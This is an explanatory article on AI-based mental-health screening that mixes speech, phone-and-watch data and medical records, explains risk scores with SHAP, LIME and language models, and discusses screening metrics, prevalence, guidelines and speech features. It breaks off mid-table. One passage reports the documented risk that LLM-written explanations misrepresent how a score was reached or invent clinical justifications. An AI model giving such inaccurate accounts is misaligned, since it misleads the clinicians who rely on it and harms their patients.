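# Mental-health screening with AI that combines speech, behaviour and patient records, and explains its risk scores in words

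## What these systems do and how a screening test is judged

Mental-health screening means testing people who have no known diagnosis to decide which of them need a full assessment. The usual instrument is a questionnaire. Over the past decade or so, researchers have looked for the same information in data that people produce anyway, such as their speech, phone and watch logs, and medical records. A machine-learning model uses this data to calculate a risk score, a number for how likely someone is to have a condition such as depression. The score alone gives a clinician little information, so some designers add software that calculates how much each input contributed to it, and a large language model (a text-producing system like the one behind ChatGPT) that explains those contributions in a short text.

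Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, give the usual reason for going beyond questionnaires: self-report works only if people take part, know their own state and are willing to disclose it, and stigma, cognitive decline or a language barrier can prevent any of these. A language barrier is also a problem for speech models. Researchers mostly hope to screen people using conversations that would happen anyway. Kiuchi, Kashihara and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal AI for Same-Session Estimation of PHQ-9 Screen-Positive Status*, recorded half-hour interviews for their research, but they do not propose replacing the nine-question PHQ-9 with such interviews.

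### One patient, from recording to decision

In this invented example, a 52-year-old woman sees her general practitioner about back pain and has agreed to let the practice's screening system run. She records herself talking about her week for two minutes. Her phone and watch have logged four weeks of steps, bedtimes and screen unlocks. The practice already has her record of diagnoses, prescriptions and visits.

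Software reduces all this to features, which are measurable quantities such as the average length of her pauses, the spread of her bedtimes, and whether she has ever taken an antidepressant. A predictive model combines the features and gives her a risk score of 0.34. The model was fitted to patients whose condition was known. Its average score across the practice's patients is 0.12, and the practice follows up anyone above 0.25, so the system flags her.

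The next step, attribution, divides up the gap between 0.34 and 0.12. Her long pauses add 0.09, an old antidepressant prescription adds 0.08, irregular bedtimes add 0.07, and a steady step count subtracts 0.02. SHAP, the most common attribution method, produces this kind of breakdown. LIME, the main alternative, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near her case and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. Among the depression studies in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*, 70% used SHAP as their main explanatory tool and 15% used LIME.

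A language model then receives the score, the attributions and the relevant parts of her record. It writes a short explanation saying that her estimated risk is above the follow-up threshold, mainly because of long pauses in speech, a past antidepressant prescription and irregular bedtimes, and that her activity is steady. The doctor asks the patient about her sleep and learns that she has been working night shifts since March. The shifts explain the irregular bedtimes but not the pauses or the past prescription, so the doctor carries out a proper assessment, on which any diagnosis is based.

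The doctor cannot simply subtract 0.07 and call the risk 0.27, because the attributions describe how this model arrived at its score. A model that had shift work among its inputs might have given a very different one. The explanation gives the doctor a starting point for questions.

### The 2025 proposal

*From Explainability to Action* (Kandala, Moharir and Nayak, 2025) gives the clearest description of the whole chain. In its diagram, a machine-learning model assesses risk from patient records, speech analysis and behavioural patterns. The assessment then passes through SHAP and LIME to a language model, and finally to the clinician's decision and a plan of care. The paper surveys existing work and proposes a design, but reports no experiment.

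Kandala and colleagues add the language model to translate the system's output for clinicians. Researchers have become good at computing which features mattered to a model, but clinicians have got little out of it. A SHAP chart handed to a psychiatrist in a fifteen-minute consultation is "just more data to interpret". The proposed system would look up passages in clinical guidelines and the patient's own history (retrieval-augmented generation) and pass them to the language model along with the feature attributions. The resulting summary should give the clinician the system's finding, its reasoning, the evidence for that reasoning and its level of confidence. Confidence is probably the hardest of these to provide, because SHAP and LIME don't measure it and a language model will write a fluent sentence about it anyway.

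There is some evidence that clinicians find risk scores easier to interpret when they are explained in words. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates psychosis risk from interview transcripts, and asked 28 clinical experts to rate different ways of presenting its SHAP values. On a five-point scale for interpretability, the standard word-by-word chart averaged 2.18, while a chart grouped by symptom with a written narrative beside it averaged 4.32. But a single sentence that software selected from an interview summary by its SHAP values averaged 4.25, so most of the gain may come from using sentences and symptoms, with or without a generated narrative.

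Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, drew a different conclusion from the same gap. They cite evidence that models predicting mental-health measures from sensor data barely carry over from one dataset to another, and they doubt that such predictions help much with treatment decisions. They therefore dropped the risk score and built a dashboard that uses a language model and ordinary statistical tests to describe the patient's data directly. If they are right, putting risk scores into words is misplaced effort, because a clear explanation of an unreliable score is worse than a muddled one.

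Kandala and colleagues acknowledge several risks in their own design. The text may read well and still misrepresent how the model reached its score. The language model may invent clinical justifications, which they call a critical safety failure. Explanations may leak other patients' data, and if the model is biased, the explanation will justify the biased result. They also know of no dataset for testing clinical fidelity, usefulness, fairness and stability over time together. To prevent invented justifications, they propose tying the text to guidelines and records. That should help, but it does much less to prevent misrepresentation, because an explanation can quote the diagnostic manual correctly and still name the wrong input as the main driver of the score.

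### Two jobs for a language model

In the chain above, the language model writes about a score that another model has computed. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Machine Learning Interpretability and Predictive Performance*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2025) built such a system using data from 42,464 emergency department visits by mental-health patients. A conventional model produced the risk, SHAP produced the attributions, and a language model turned them into prose using statistics on the wider patient group. Because the attributions existed separately, reviewers could check the prose against them. They found one error in 100 randomly chosen explanations, a 92 that should have been 93.

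A language model can also produce the score itself. Loweimi and colleagues gave three small open-weight models transcripts of one-to-two-minute recordings from 111 people in Scotland, and asked for anxiety and depression scores and the keywords behind them. This method provides no separate attribution to check the explanation against. For two of the models, more than 93% of the keywords occurred in the transcript, but that is only weak evidence that the models based their scores on them. Pairs of models ranked the participants very similarly (a rank correlation of up to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but cited largely different keywords (an overlap of 0.07 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). *DepressLLM* (2025) describes a similar system that judges depression from people's spoken memories and picks out the phrases that informed its judgment.

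Many real systems mix the two jobs. In *Dynamic Summary Generation for Interpretable Multimodal Depression Detection* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes clinical summaries that guide the scoring model, and the same summaries later become the report. A mistake in a summary can then affect both the score and the explanation, and the two will still agree. Ahmed and colleagues also used a language model before the scoring step, to sort patients' complaints and social circumstances into categories for the predictive model. When assessing any such system, it helps to know which text was used to produce the score and which was written after it.

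### Screening, diagnosis and predicting an event

A "risk score" may estimate whether a person has a condition now or predict a later event such as self-harm. The first kind is a screening score, which should lead only to further assessment. A diagnosis requires a clinician to assess the person against defined criteria. Researchers can test predictions of later events only by following people to see what happens to them. A score that agrees well with a depression questionnaire completed today may be poor at predicting crises next month.

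Kiuchi and colleagues explicitly distinguish detecting a person's present state from predicting future risk, and they make no claim about the latter. Their participants completed a questionnaire just before the interview, so the study tests whether voice, face and words match that day's answers. Ahmed and colleagues predicted an event, a return to the emergency department within 30 days. Kandala and colleagues cite that paper as work on suicide risk, which shows how easily the targets are confused. Fong and colleagues' target, "clinical high risk", falls between the two. They stress that it is not a diagnosis. It is a present state that assessors can identify by interview, but it matters because of what may follow.

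Monitoring is different from all of these. *LENS* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to describe symptoms from phone and watch data, with the aim of using it for patients already in care. All 258 participants had a diagnosis of major depression, so the study cannot show whether the method would identify depressed people in a general population.

### The questionnaires

Most of these systems learn from questionnaire scores or are tested against them. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine questions, one for each criterion of a major depressive episode. Each is scored 0 to 3 by how often the problem occurred in the past two weeks, so the total runs from 0 to 27, and the usual cut-off is 10 or more. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm. The HADS (Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale) gives separate anxiety and depression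 scores from 0 to 21, with 8 to 10 borderline and 11 or more in the clinical range.

### The measures

*The validity of the patient health Questionnaire-9 to screen for depression* reports on 323 people with type 2 diabetes at clinics in Malawi. They answered the PHQ-9, and a structured clinical interview served as the reference standard, the assessment that researchers check a test against. The interviews identified minor or major depression in 133 people, none of whom the clinics' staff had diagnosed. The researchers found that a cut-off of 6 worked best in this group, and the first five examples below use it.

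| Measure | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of people with the condition whom the test flags | 93%: about 124 of the 133 depressed patients |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged | 78%: about 148 of the other 190 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV, or precision) | Share of flagged people who have the condition | 74%: roughly three in four of those flagged |
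| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged people who do not have it | 94%: about 6 in 100 of those unflagged were depressed after all |
| AUC | Chance that a random person with the condition scores higher than a random person without it; 0.5 is guessing | 0.93 |
| Macro-F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, worked out for each class and then averaged | A model that flags nobody, in a group with 20 depressed people out of 100, is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.44 |
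| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies | Of 100 patients with scores near 0.34, about 34 have the condition |

The 74% comes from a group in which 41% were depressed, and it would be lower where depression is rarer. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled analysis by Negeri and colleagues of 44,503 participants, in which the PHQ-9 questionnaire, at the usual cut-off of 10, had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.85 each against semi-structured interviews. A new system has to approach this accuracy, and the PHQ-9 costs almost nothing.

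Moving a test's cut-off to raise sensitivity generally lowers specificity, and vice versa. Raising the Malawian cut-off from 6 to 7 would have spared about 15 people a false alarm but missed about 17 more people with depression. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many assessments a clinic can carry out. AUC summarises performance over every possible cut-off, so it is useful for comparing models but doesn't help in choosing a cut-off.

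Machine-learning papers often report F1 for the condition alone. The guidance in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) considers this an important flaw for clinical use, because the formula leaves out the people a test correctly clears. F1 can therefore hide poor performance on healthy people. One of Fong and colleagues' baseline models flagged 96% of the high-risk participants but correctly cleared only 40% of the healthy ones. Macro-F1 is better in this respect because it also scores the healthy class, but the guidance emphasises discrimination (how well scores separate people, which AUC measures), calibration, and clinical utility (whether using the model improves decisions on average).

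Calibration is especially important when a system puts its scores into words. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank people well and still give every one of them a misleading percentage. Kiuchi and colleagues measured the calibration slope, which compares differences in predicted risk with differences in actual outcomes and should be close to 1. Their models had slopes of about 0.1, even after a correction step. With a slope that low, a large gap between two people's predicted risks means very little, and readers should not take a 34% risk in a narrative literally.

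### How much of the chain anyone has tested

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the whole process on patients, from analysing their speech, behaviour and records to a clinician reading the written explanation and acting on it. The closest studies each test part of it.

| Study | Inputs | Computed result | Written explanation | How the authors tested it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
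| Ahmed and colleagues | Hospital records | Emergency return within 30 days, with SHAP | Yes | Past visits; two experts checked the narratives |
| Fong and colleagues | Interview transcripts | Psychosis risk, with SHAP | Yes | Held-out transcripts; 28 experts rated the formats |
| Zou and colleagues | Notes, transcripts, surveys, phone and wearable data | No risk score | Yes | 16 clinicians reviewed simulated patients |
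| Xu and colleagues | Phone and wearable data | No separate risk score | Yes | 13 professionals assessed 117 narratives |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | Voice, face and words | PHQ-9 of 10 or more, same session | No | Cross-validation on 103 people |

Ahmed and colleagues come closest in structure, but they report that they did not assess the effect on clinicians' decisions or trust. A wider review, *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), also found few studies that evaluate language models in real-world care. Another, *Generative multimodal large language models in mental health care* (Teles, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), describes most of the evidence on models that take in several kinds of data as exploratory or proof of concept.

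A system whose parts each test well can still perform poorly as a whole, because errors in one part affect the next. When Loweimi and colleagues replaced human transcripts with automatic ones that got about 10% of the words wrong, the results of two of their three language models barely changed. But the consistency of the third model's depression scores across repeated runs fell from 0.82 to 0.38 (the model was Llama-3.1-8B). Phi-4's anxiety scores became slightly more accurate, because the transcription software left out the "erm"s, which Phi-4 had been treating too readily as signs of anxiety.

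## Deciding whom to screen, for what, and against which reference

Before any patient made a recording, the practice in the invented example decided to look for current depression in adults who came in for any reason. It also decided that a score above 0.25 would lead to a conversation with the doctor and, if needed, a full assessment. The same software could be useful under one set of decisions and harmful under another. In research, such decisions are often settled by default, because the dataset already determines who is studied and which form is used to define depression.

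### Condition or event, and over what period

The period a score covers matters whether the score describes a present condition or predicts an event. The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, so if a model uses four weeks of phone data, half of that data falls outside the period the answers cover. For events, a shorter prediction window is more useful because a clinician can act more easily on a risk within the next month than on one within five years, but it leaves far fewer events for the model to learn from.

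The study population should resemble the people whom the system will screen. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that grades preventive care, wrote the advice in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) for adults with no diagnosed mental disorder and no recognisable signs of depression. Studies that recruit only diagnosed patients and healthy volunteers leave out the mild and doubtful cases common in ordinary clinics, so a model will usually look more accurate in the study than it would be in a clinic.

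### Prevalence and the meaning of a positive result

Positive predictive value depends on sensitivity (Se), specificity (Sp) and prevalence (p), the share of screened people who have the condition:

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all screened people whom the test flags correctly, and the denominator is the share whom it flags, correctly or not. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 and a prevalence of 8%, the PPV is 0.064 / 0.248, or 26%. The table applies the same test to three groups of 1,000 people.

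| Prevalence | Have the condition | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Missed | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 300 | 240 | 140 | 60 | 63% |
| 8% | 80 | 64 | 184 | 16 | 26% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 4 | 199 | 1 | 2% |

A positive result from this test multiplies the odds of having the condition by four (0.80 / 0.20) in every group, so the odds remain small in groups where the condition is very rare.

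A prevalence of about 30% is typical of research datasets. *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* (Hamza-Cherif and Settouti, 2026) uses recorded interviews with 180 participants from the public DAIC-WOZ dataset, 31% of whom scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Some groups in the general population report symptoms at similar rates. The UK National Screening Committee's evidence map, *Screening for depression in adults* (2026), cites a 2022 survey in which 35% of disabled adults and 28% of people aged 16 to 29 in Great Britain reported more severe depressive symptoms. The figure for all adults was 16%, about twice the rate of major depression in comparable countries, so symptom surveys probably overstate how many people a diagnostic interview would identify.

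The 8% row resembles the general adult population. *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?* (Stevermer and Cronk, 2026) gives an annual prevalence of major depression of 8.3% in the United States in 2021 and 7.6% in Canada in 2022. These figures are too high for a screening programme because they count anyone who was depressed at some point in the year, including people who already have a diagnosis. The USPSTF cites an estimate that only half of patients with major depression are identified. If a clinic excludes the identified half, about 4% of the remaining patients have the condition, and the PPV drops to about 15%.

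Estimates for real questionnaires vary in much the same way. The UK NSC map gives them a PPV of 10–32% in the general population. *Universal Depression Screening in Primary Care* (2022) reports that 77% of positive PHQ-9 results in primary care are false, a PPV of 23%. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) estimates that screening 100 people with the PHQ-9 produces 9 true positives, 13 false positives and 2 missed cases. That is a PPV of 41% in a group where 11% are depressed. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about prevalence.

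The 0.5% row is close to the rate of rare events over short periods. In antidepressant trials pooled by the USPSTF, 0.7% of people taking the drugs and 0.3% of those taking placebo attempted suicide. At a rate of 0.5%, a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 would need a specificity of about 99.6% for half of the people it flags to be true cases. Suicide deaths are rarer still, at roughly 18 per 100,000 US adults in 2019, and at that rate one in 1,400 people flagged by the test in the table would be a true case. The same limits apply to risk models built on patient records.

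### Questionnaire or interview as the reference standard

The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test detects the condition itself. For depression, the best available check is usually a semi-structured interview, in which a trained clinician works through the diagnostic criteria and can ask follow-up questions. The USPSTF gives the PHQ-9 a sensitivity of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.79–0.89) and a specificity of 0.85 (0.82–0.87), based on 47 studies of 11,234 people. The two-question PHQ-2, at a cut-off of 2, found 91% of cases but correctly ruled out depression in only 67% of people without it. The UK NSC map cites a lower sensitivity (0.77–0.81) and a higher specificity (0.91–0.94) for the PHQ-9, so designers shouldn't treat 0.85 as a constant.

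Many AI studies use a PHQ score of 10 or more as the label instead of a diagnostic interview. The model then learns to predict the questionnaire result, even when that result is wrong. At 8% prevalence, a model that reproduced PHQ-9 results perfectly would flag 206 of every 1,000 people, of whom 68 would be depressed.

An imperfect model does worse. Suppose a speech model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 against the PHQ-9, and the PHQ-9 has 0.85 for each against interviews. The questionnaire identifies 85% of depressed people, and the model flags 80% of those. It also flags 20% of the 15% whom the questionnaire missed. Its sensitivity against the interview is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71, and its specificity is also 0.71. At 8% prevalence, its PPV is 18%, compared with 26% if both were 0.80. The calculation assumes that the model's disagreements with the questionnaire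 are unrelated to whether the person is depressed. Developers hope that this is wrong and that voices reveal some depression that questionnaires miss, but a study needs interviews to test this.

Researchers avoid interviews because they take up clinicians' time. One compromise is to give everyone the questionnaire, then interview people whenever the model and the questionnaire disagree, along with a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to account for the sampling.

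A questionnaire label also means that every participant has already taken a quick test. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's combined model of words, face and voice had a sensitivity of 0.411 and a specificity of 0.669 against the PHQ-8. It flagged 64 people, of whom 23 (36%) had a positive questionnaire, compared with the 31% expected from picking people in the group at random. Other systems report much better results, but for all of them the extra recording and computing has to be justified against a form that takes a few minutes. The label can also be wrong. In E-DAIC, a related dataset, 20 of 275 records are officially labelled "not depressed" despite a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more.

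### People who cannot or will not self-report

The best argument for passive signals is that they could reach people whom questionnaires miss. Loweimi and colleagues make this argument for speech, but their data can't test it. Every participant had completed the HADS, and the researchers judged the language models by how closely their estimates followed those answers (rank correlations of 0.38–0.56 for the two more consistent models). If a participant had hidden her depression on the form but sounded depressed in the recording, a model that detected it would have scored worse.

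Such a system could also add only limited benefit for people who do fill in the form. At 8% prevalence, the PHQ-9 misses about 12 depressed people per 1,000 screened. Running a passive test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 on everyone who screened negative would find about 10 of these 12, but would also flag 156 people without depression. Only 6% of those flagged at this stage would be depressed.

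The case for AI screening is better for people who have no usable questionnaire result, such as some patients with dementia. Researchers could test it by enrolling these patients and comparing the system with a clinician's assessment that includes what relatives have noticed. Patients who refuse questionnaires are harder to screen, because someone who won't report low mood on a form may not mention it in a recording either, and may not agree to be recorded. For patients with a language barrier, having someone read a translated questionnaire aloud is cheaper than using the AI system.

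### What official bodies recommend on depression

Even a perfect test is of little value if screening for depression doesn't help people, and national bodies disagree about whether it does. The USPSTF recommends screening all adults, including older people and those who are pregnant or have recently given birth. It grades this recommendation B, meaning moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care strongly recommends against screening adults with questionnaires and cut-off scores, even those at higher risk, though it still wants clinicians to ask about well-being and watch for symptoms. Earlier, in 2022, *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period*, by Lang, Colquhoun and colleagues, made a weaker, conditional recommendation against such screening in pregnancy and the year after birth.

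The UK committee doesn't recommend screening either. UK NSC (2026) lists the reasons from its 2020 review: the test would wrongly identify many people, and it was unclear whether screening reduced the harm depression does, whether treating mild cases prevented severe ones, and how well the UK identified and managed depression. Its new evidence map advises shelving the topic until important new evidence appears. The consultation on that advice closed on 3 August 2026, and the 2020 position still appears to stand.

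The US and Canadian panels disagree mainly because they counted different trials. Stevermer and Cronk explain that the Canadian review accepted only trials that compared screened and unscreened people, and found three, with 3,804 participants. The US review included 17 trials with 18,437 participants, but only four of them had an unscreened control group. In the other 13, everyone completed the questionnaire, but only the clinicians in the intervention group saw the results. Those trials show the effect of giving clinicians a score, and giving clinicians a score is quite close to what an AI screening system does. Only one trial, of new mothers in Hong Kong, was in both reviews. The US panel left out the other two Canadian trials because their participants all had osteoarthritis or heart disease. Stevermer and Cronk defend the US panel's choice, and Stevermer was a member of that panel when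 they wrote the article.

The USPSTF also doesn't consider the cost of a service, while the Canadian task force worried about diverting scarce mental-health care from people already known to need it. The USPSTF's 2023 advice on adults remains in place, but the American position may be less settled than it looks. According to *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026), the USPSTF met in November 2026 with eight new members, its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025.

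### What the trials found

The US review found that screening programmes lowered the odds of being depressed about six months later by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, eight trials) and raised the odds of remission among people who had symptoms at the start. But average symptom scores didn't clearly improve, and 93% of the participants were women. Most programmes also added other support, such as care managers, so the review is much stronger evidence for screening combined with organised care than for sending a doctor a score.

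The UK NSC map describes a US trial that randomly assigned 1,500 heart patients with no history of depression to screening with treatment for those who tested positive, screening with only a notice to the clinician, or no screening. After 18 months, the groups had averaged 343, 351 and 339 depression-free days respectively, and quality of life had changed equally in all three. Offering treatment made no measurable difference to these averages, but most people in a screened group aren't depressed, so an average over the whole group can hide a real benefit to a few.

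The largest study in the map followed nearly five million adults in Taiwan who had a health check with two screening questions, and an equal number who had not. The screened group was more likely to start depression treatment (hazard ratio 1.63) and slightly less likely to enter psychiatric hospital (0.93). Suicide rates didn't differ overall, though the risk was higher among screened people aged 65 and over. The study wasn't randomised, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the differences between people who attend health checks and people who don't.

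### Screening for suicide risk

The US Preventive Services Task Force considers the evidence insufficient to judge whether screening for suicide risk does more good than harm, although the US Department of Veterans Affairs screens all veterans. The argument for screening is that 83% of people who die by suicide saw a primary care clinician in the year before. But the task force found only one trial of the screening itself, which followed 443 people for two weeks and recorded one suicide attempt.

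Finding people at risk also helps only if there is something useful to offer them. In a trial of 18,882 adults whose PHQ-9 answers suggested a raised risk of suicide, an offer of care management didn't change the rate of attempts, and a low-intensity online skills course increased it by about 29%. A false alarm in such a programme could therefore do more harm than wasting an appointment.

### The cut-off and what follows it

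If a score is well calibrated, one in four people who score exactly 0.25 has the condition, so a practice that sets its cut-off there accepts three unnecessary assessments for each necessary one among people at that score. The practice also needs enough staff to do all the assessments. At 8% prevalence, the test in the table would send 248 people in 1,000 for assessment, which would take 124 hours at half an hour each.

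A cheaper next step is to give the PHQ-9 only to the people whom the passive score flags. If the two tests made their errors independently, 82 people would go on to a full assessment and 54 of them would be depressed. Giving everyone the PHQ-9 instead would send 206 people for assessment and find 68 who are depressed. Using the passive score first would therefore save 124 assessments and 752 questionnaires but miss 14 more depressed people. Assuming independence is generous, though, because a model trained on questionnaire scores will tend to flag the same healthy people that the questionnaire flags, so the PHQ-9 would clear fewer of them.

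## Measuring speech and language

The 52-year-old patient recorded herself for two minutes, and her long pauses added 0.09 to her risk score. To calculate that number, software had to find her speech in the audio, decide which silences counted as pauses, and turn the result into features. Developers' choices at each step can shift the score considerably.

### From recording to transcript

When a patient is recorded alone, software has no other speakers to remove, but in a recorded consultation, less than half of the speech may be the patient's. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) analysed 1,108 primary care visits. The average transcript was 2,374 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and patients produced only 1,034 of them. One program split the audio by speaker (diarisation), and another labelled each speaker as patient, doctor or other. The labels were 95% accurate when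 the split was right. When the split is wrong, a doctor's question about hopelessness can end up among the patient's words. Even when the labels are correct, a model can learn to predict depression from the interviewer's prompts instead of the patient's speech.

The software then converts the audio to a standard format, usually one channel at 16,000 samples per second, and often rescales the volume. Rescaling reduces differences between microphones but also discards much of the information about how loudly the person spoke.

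Next, a voice activity detector marks each moment as speech or silence. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) counted any silence of at least a tenth of a second as a pause. By that definition, healthy volunteers paused about 80 times in a 31-second story, so many of the pauses must have been too short for a listener to notice. Another study, using a different method, found between one and four pauses in recordings of about a minute. A doctor who reads "long pauses" in an explanation can't tell which kind of pause it means unless the developers define it.

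Finally, a speech recogniser produces the transcript. In the primary care study, it got about 45% of the words wrong, although the researchers think this figure overstates the errors, partly because the human transcripts contained placeholders and notes. Some developers discard recordings that are hard to transcribe. This improves the data but is more likely to exclude people who mumble or speak very quietly, some of whom may be the most depressed.

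### What the features measure

Two symptoms of depression could plausibly change a voice. One is psychomotor slowing, in which movement and thought slow down. Speaking requires fine control of the breath, larynx and tongue, so this slowing should make speech slower and less precise. The other is flat affect, a reduced outward expression of emotion, which should make the voice more monotonous. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviews 68 studies and records how each feature usually changes in depression.

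| Feature | What the software measures | Why depression might change it | Usual direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | Vibrations of the vocal folds per second, and how much the rate varies | Less emotional expression, less muscular effort | Lower or less variable (47 studies) |
| Loudness | Average sound level and its variation | Less breath pressure and effort | Quieter (38 studies) |
| Speaking rate | Words or syllables per second | Slower movement and thought | Slower (19 studies) |
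| Pauses | Number and length of silences | Slower planning and word-finding | Longer or more frequent (27 studies) |
| Voice quality | Irregularity and noise in the vibration | Weaker control of the larynx | Variable, often less steady (27 studies) |

Voice quality needs the most precise measurement. Jitter is the average difference in length between one vibration and the next, as a percentage of the average length, and shimmer is the same calculation for the size of the vibration. In a voice at 200 vibrations per second, each one lasts 5 milliseconds, so a jitter of 1% is a difference of a twentieth of a millisecond. Both measures work best on a single held vowel, because pitch and loudness change constantly in ordinary speech and inflate them.

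Many models also use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies. They often improve accuracy, but Uy and colleagues found no consistent direction of change in depression. In *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, the second coefficient mattered most in five of seven models, whereas Menne and colleagues found differences mainly in the first and third. Researchers can attribute any of these findings to changes in muscle tension or tongue movement, but they mostly do so after seeing the result.

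Software can calculate vocabulary range, sentence complexity, the share of words such as "I" and "me", and how negative the words are from the transcript. Studies have generally found that depressed people's language is more negative and more focused on themselves.

These speech changes aren't specific to depression. *How AI can help with early schizophrenia diagnosis* (Landon, 2026) explains that people with schizophrenia may also speak in a monotone, pause for longer and vary their volume less. A Dutch team used 88 acoustic features to distinguish people with schizophrenia from healthy people with 86.2% accuracy, but comparing one condition with good health can't show which condition a flagged person has.

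### Standard feature sets and learned representations

Researchers usually use ready-made sets of acoustic features. The most common, eGeMAPS (the extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set), has 88 measures of pitch, loudness, timing, voice quality and the spread of energy across frequencies. COVAREP is a free toolkit that concentrates on how the vocal folds open and close. Its features are popular partly because they come already computed with the DAIC-WOZ interviews. A fixed set makes studies easier to compare, and clinicians can understand at least some of the measures, such as pitch and loudness.

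Alternatively, a neural network can choose what to measure. A network trained on large amounts of speech turns a recording into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures patterns in the sound, and similar networks do the same for text. *A multimodal Bayesian Network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction* (Norbury, Fairs and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,024 numbers for the sound and 768 for the words. SHAP can calculate how much each number contributed to a risk score, but nobody can tell a doctor what an individual number means. Embeddings also capture much that is unrelated to health. Uy and colleagues describe a study in which the largest differences between speech embeddings reflected the speakers' sex and identity, not depression.

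Norbury and colleagues make their risk score partly explainable by predicting symptoms first. Their networks use the embeddings, along with simpler timing and word features, to predict each symptom on the PHQ-8 and on a similar anxiety questionnaire. A Bayesian network, which represents how symptoms and conditions depend on each other, then combines the predictions into a risk score. The doctor can see which symptoms raised the score and remove one that has another cause. For the patient on night shifts, the doctor could remove poor sleep and get a new score, which a SHAP chart doesn't allow. But the doctor still wouldn't know what in her voice had suggested poor sleep, and the model is much weaker at recognising sleep problems (AUC 0.71) than depression as a whole (0.84).

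### A test of features that clinicians can understand

Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate a model can be if it uses only features with names. In *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, they computed 82 such features from each recording. Most were simple measures such as pitch range, pause length and vocabulary, but a few came from other models, including an estimate of sadness in the voice and a sarcasm detector that was about 70% accurate. The researchers fitted XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, separately to five datasets, and ranked the features with SHAP and LIME.

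| Dataset | Speakers | Label | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StressID | 65 people doing laboratory tasks | Stressed or not | Accuracy 0.70 |
| DAIC-WOZ | English speakers talking to a virtual interviewer | PHQ-8 score | AUC 0.63 |
| Androids | 118 Italian speakers | Clinical diagnosis of depression | AUC 0.88 |
| EATD | 162 Chinese speakers | Self-rated depression scale | AUC 0.73 |
| Intake data from a mental-health company | About 200 people | Questionnaires for depression, anxiety and ADHD | AUC 0.63, 0.59 and 0.67 |

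The model did best at distinguishing diagnosed patients from healthy people. On the intake data, which are closest to real use, it was only a little better than guessing. The researchers also set the depression cut-off at a PHQ-9 score of 15, so the "not depressed" group included people scoring 10 to 14, whom most studies count as depressed.

Negative emotion was the most consistent sign of depression across the four datasets. The emotion model gave depressed speakers higher sadness scores in Androids and EATD, and their words were more negative in Androids and the intake data. Pauses were less consistent. Depressed speakers paused more in DAIC-WOZ and Androids but less in EATD, and in the intake data they made fewer pauses of one to two seconds. Most of these differences were no longer significant after correction for the number of features tested. For ADHD, the strongest signs were repetition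 and frequent changes of verb tense, but only the intake data included ADHD, so it is unknown whether these signs would appear in other datasets.

The paper's abstract describes "stable and consistent relationships" between symptoms and voice irregularities such as shimmer and jitter, but its results don't support this very well. Shimmer was higher in depressed Italian speakers but lower in stressed speakers in StressID. When the researchers trained models on one group of features at a time, voice quality was the weakest group, and the group containing pitch, loudness and timing was the strongest.

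Using only these named features seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. On the three public depression datasets, they reached F1 scores of 0.56, 0.77 and 0.54, while neural networks in earlier papers had reached 0.64, 0.83 and 0.71. On StressID, the named features did better, scoring 0.81 against 0.70 for a model using a speech embedding. These comparisons are rough because the earlier papers may have divided the data differently, but a loss of 6 to 17 points on the depression datasets is large enough to matter.

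### How well speech alone detects depression

*Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest estimate, pooling 105 studies. Because many studies tried several models, it averages their best and worst results separately.

| Measure | Average of the best results | Average of the worst results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.66 |
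| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.60 |

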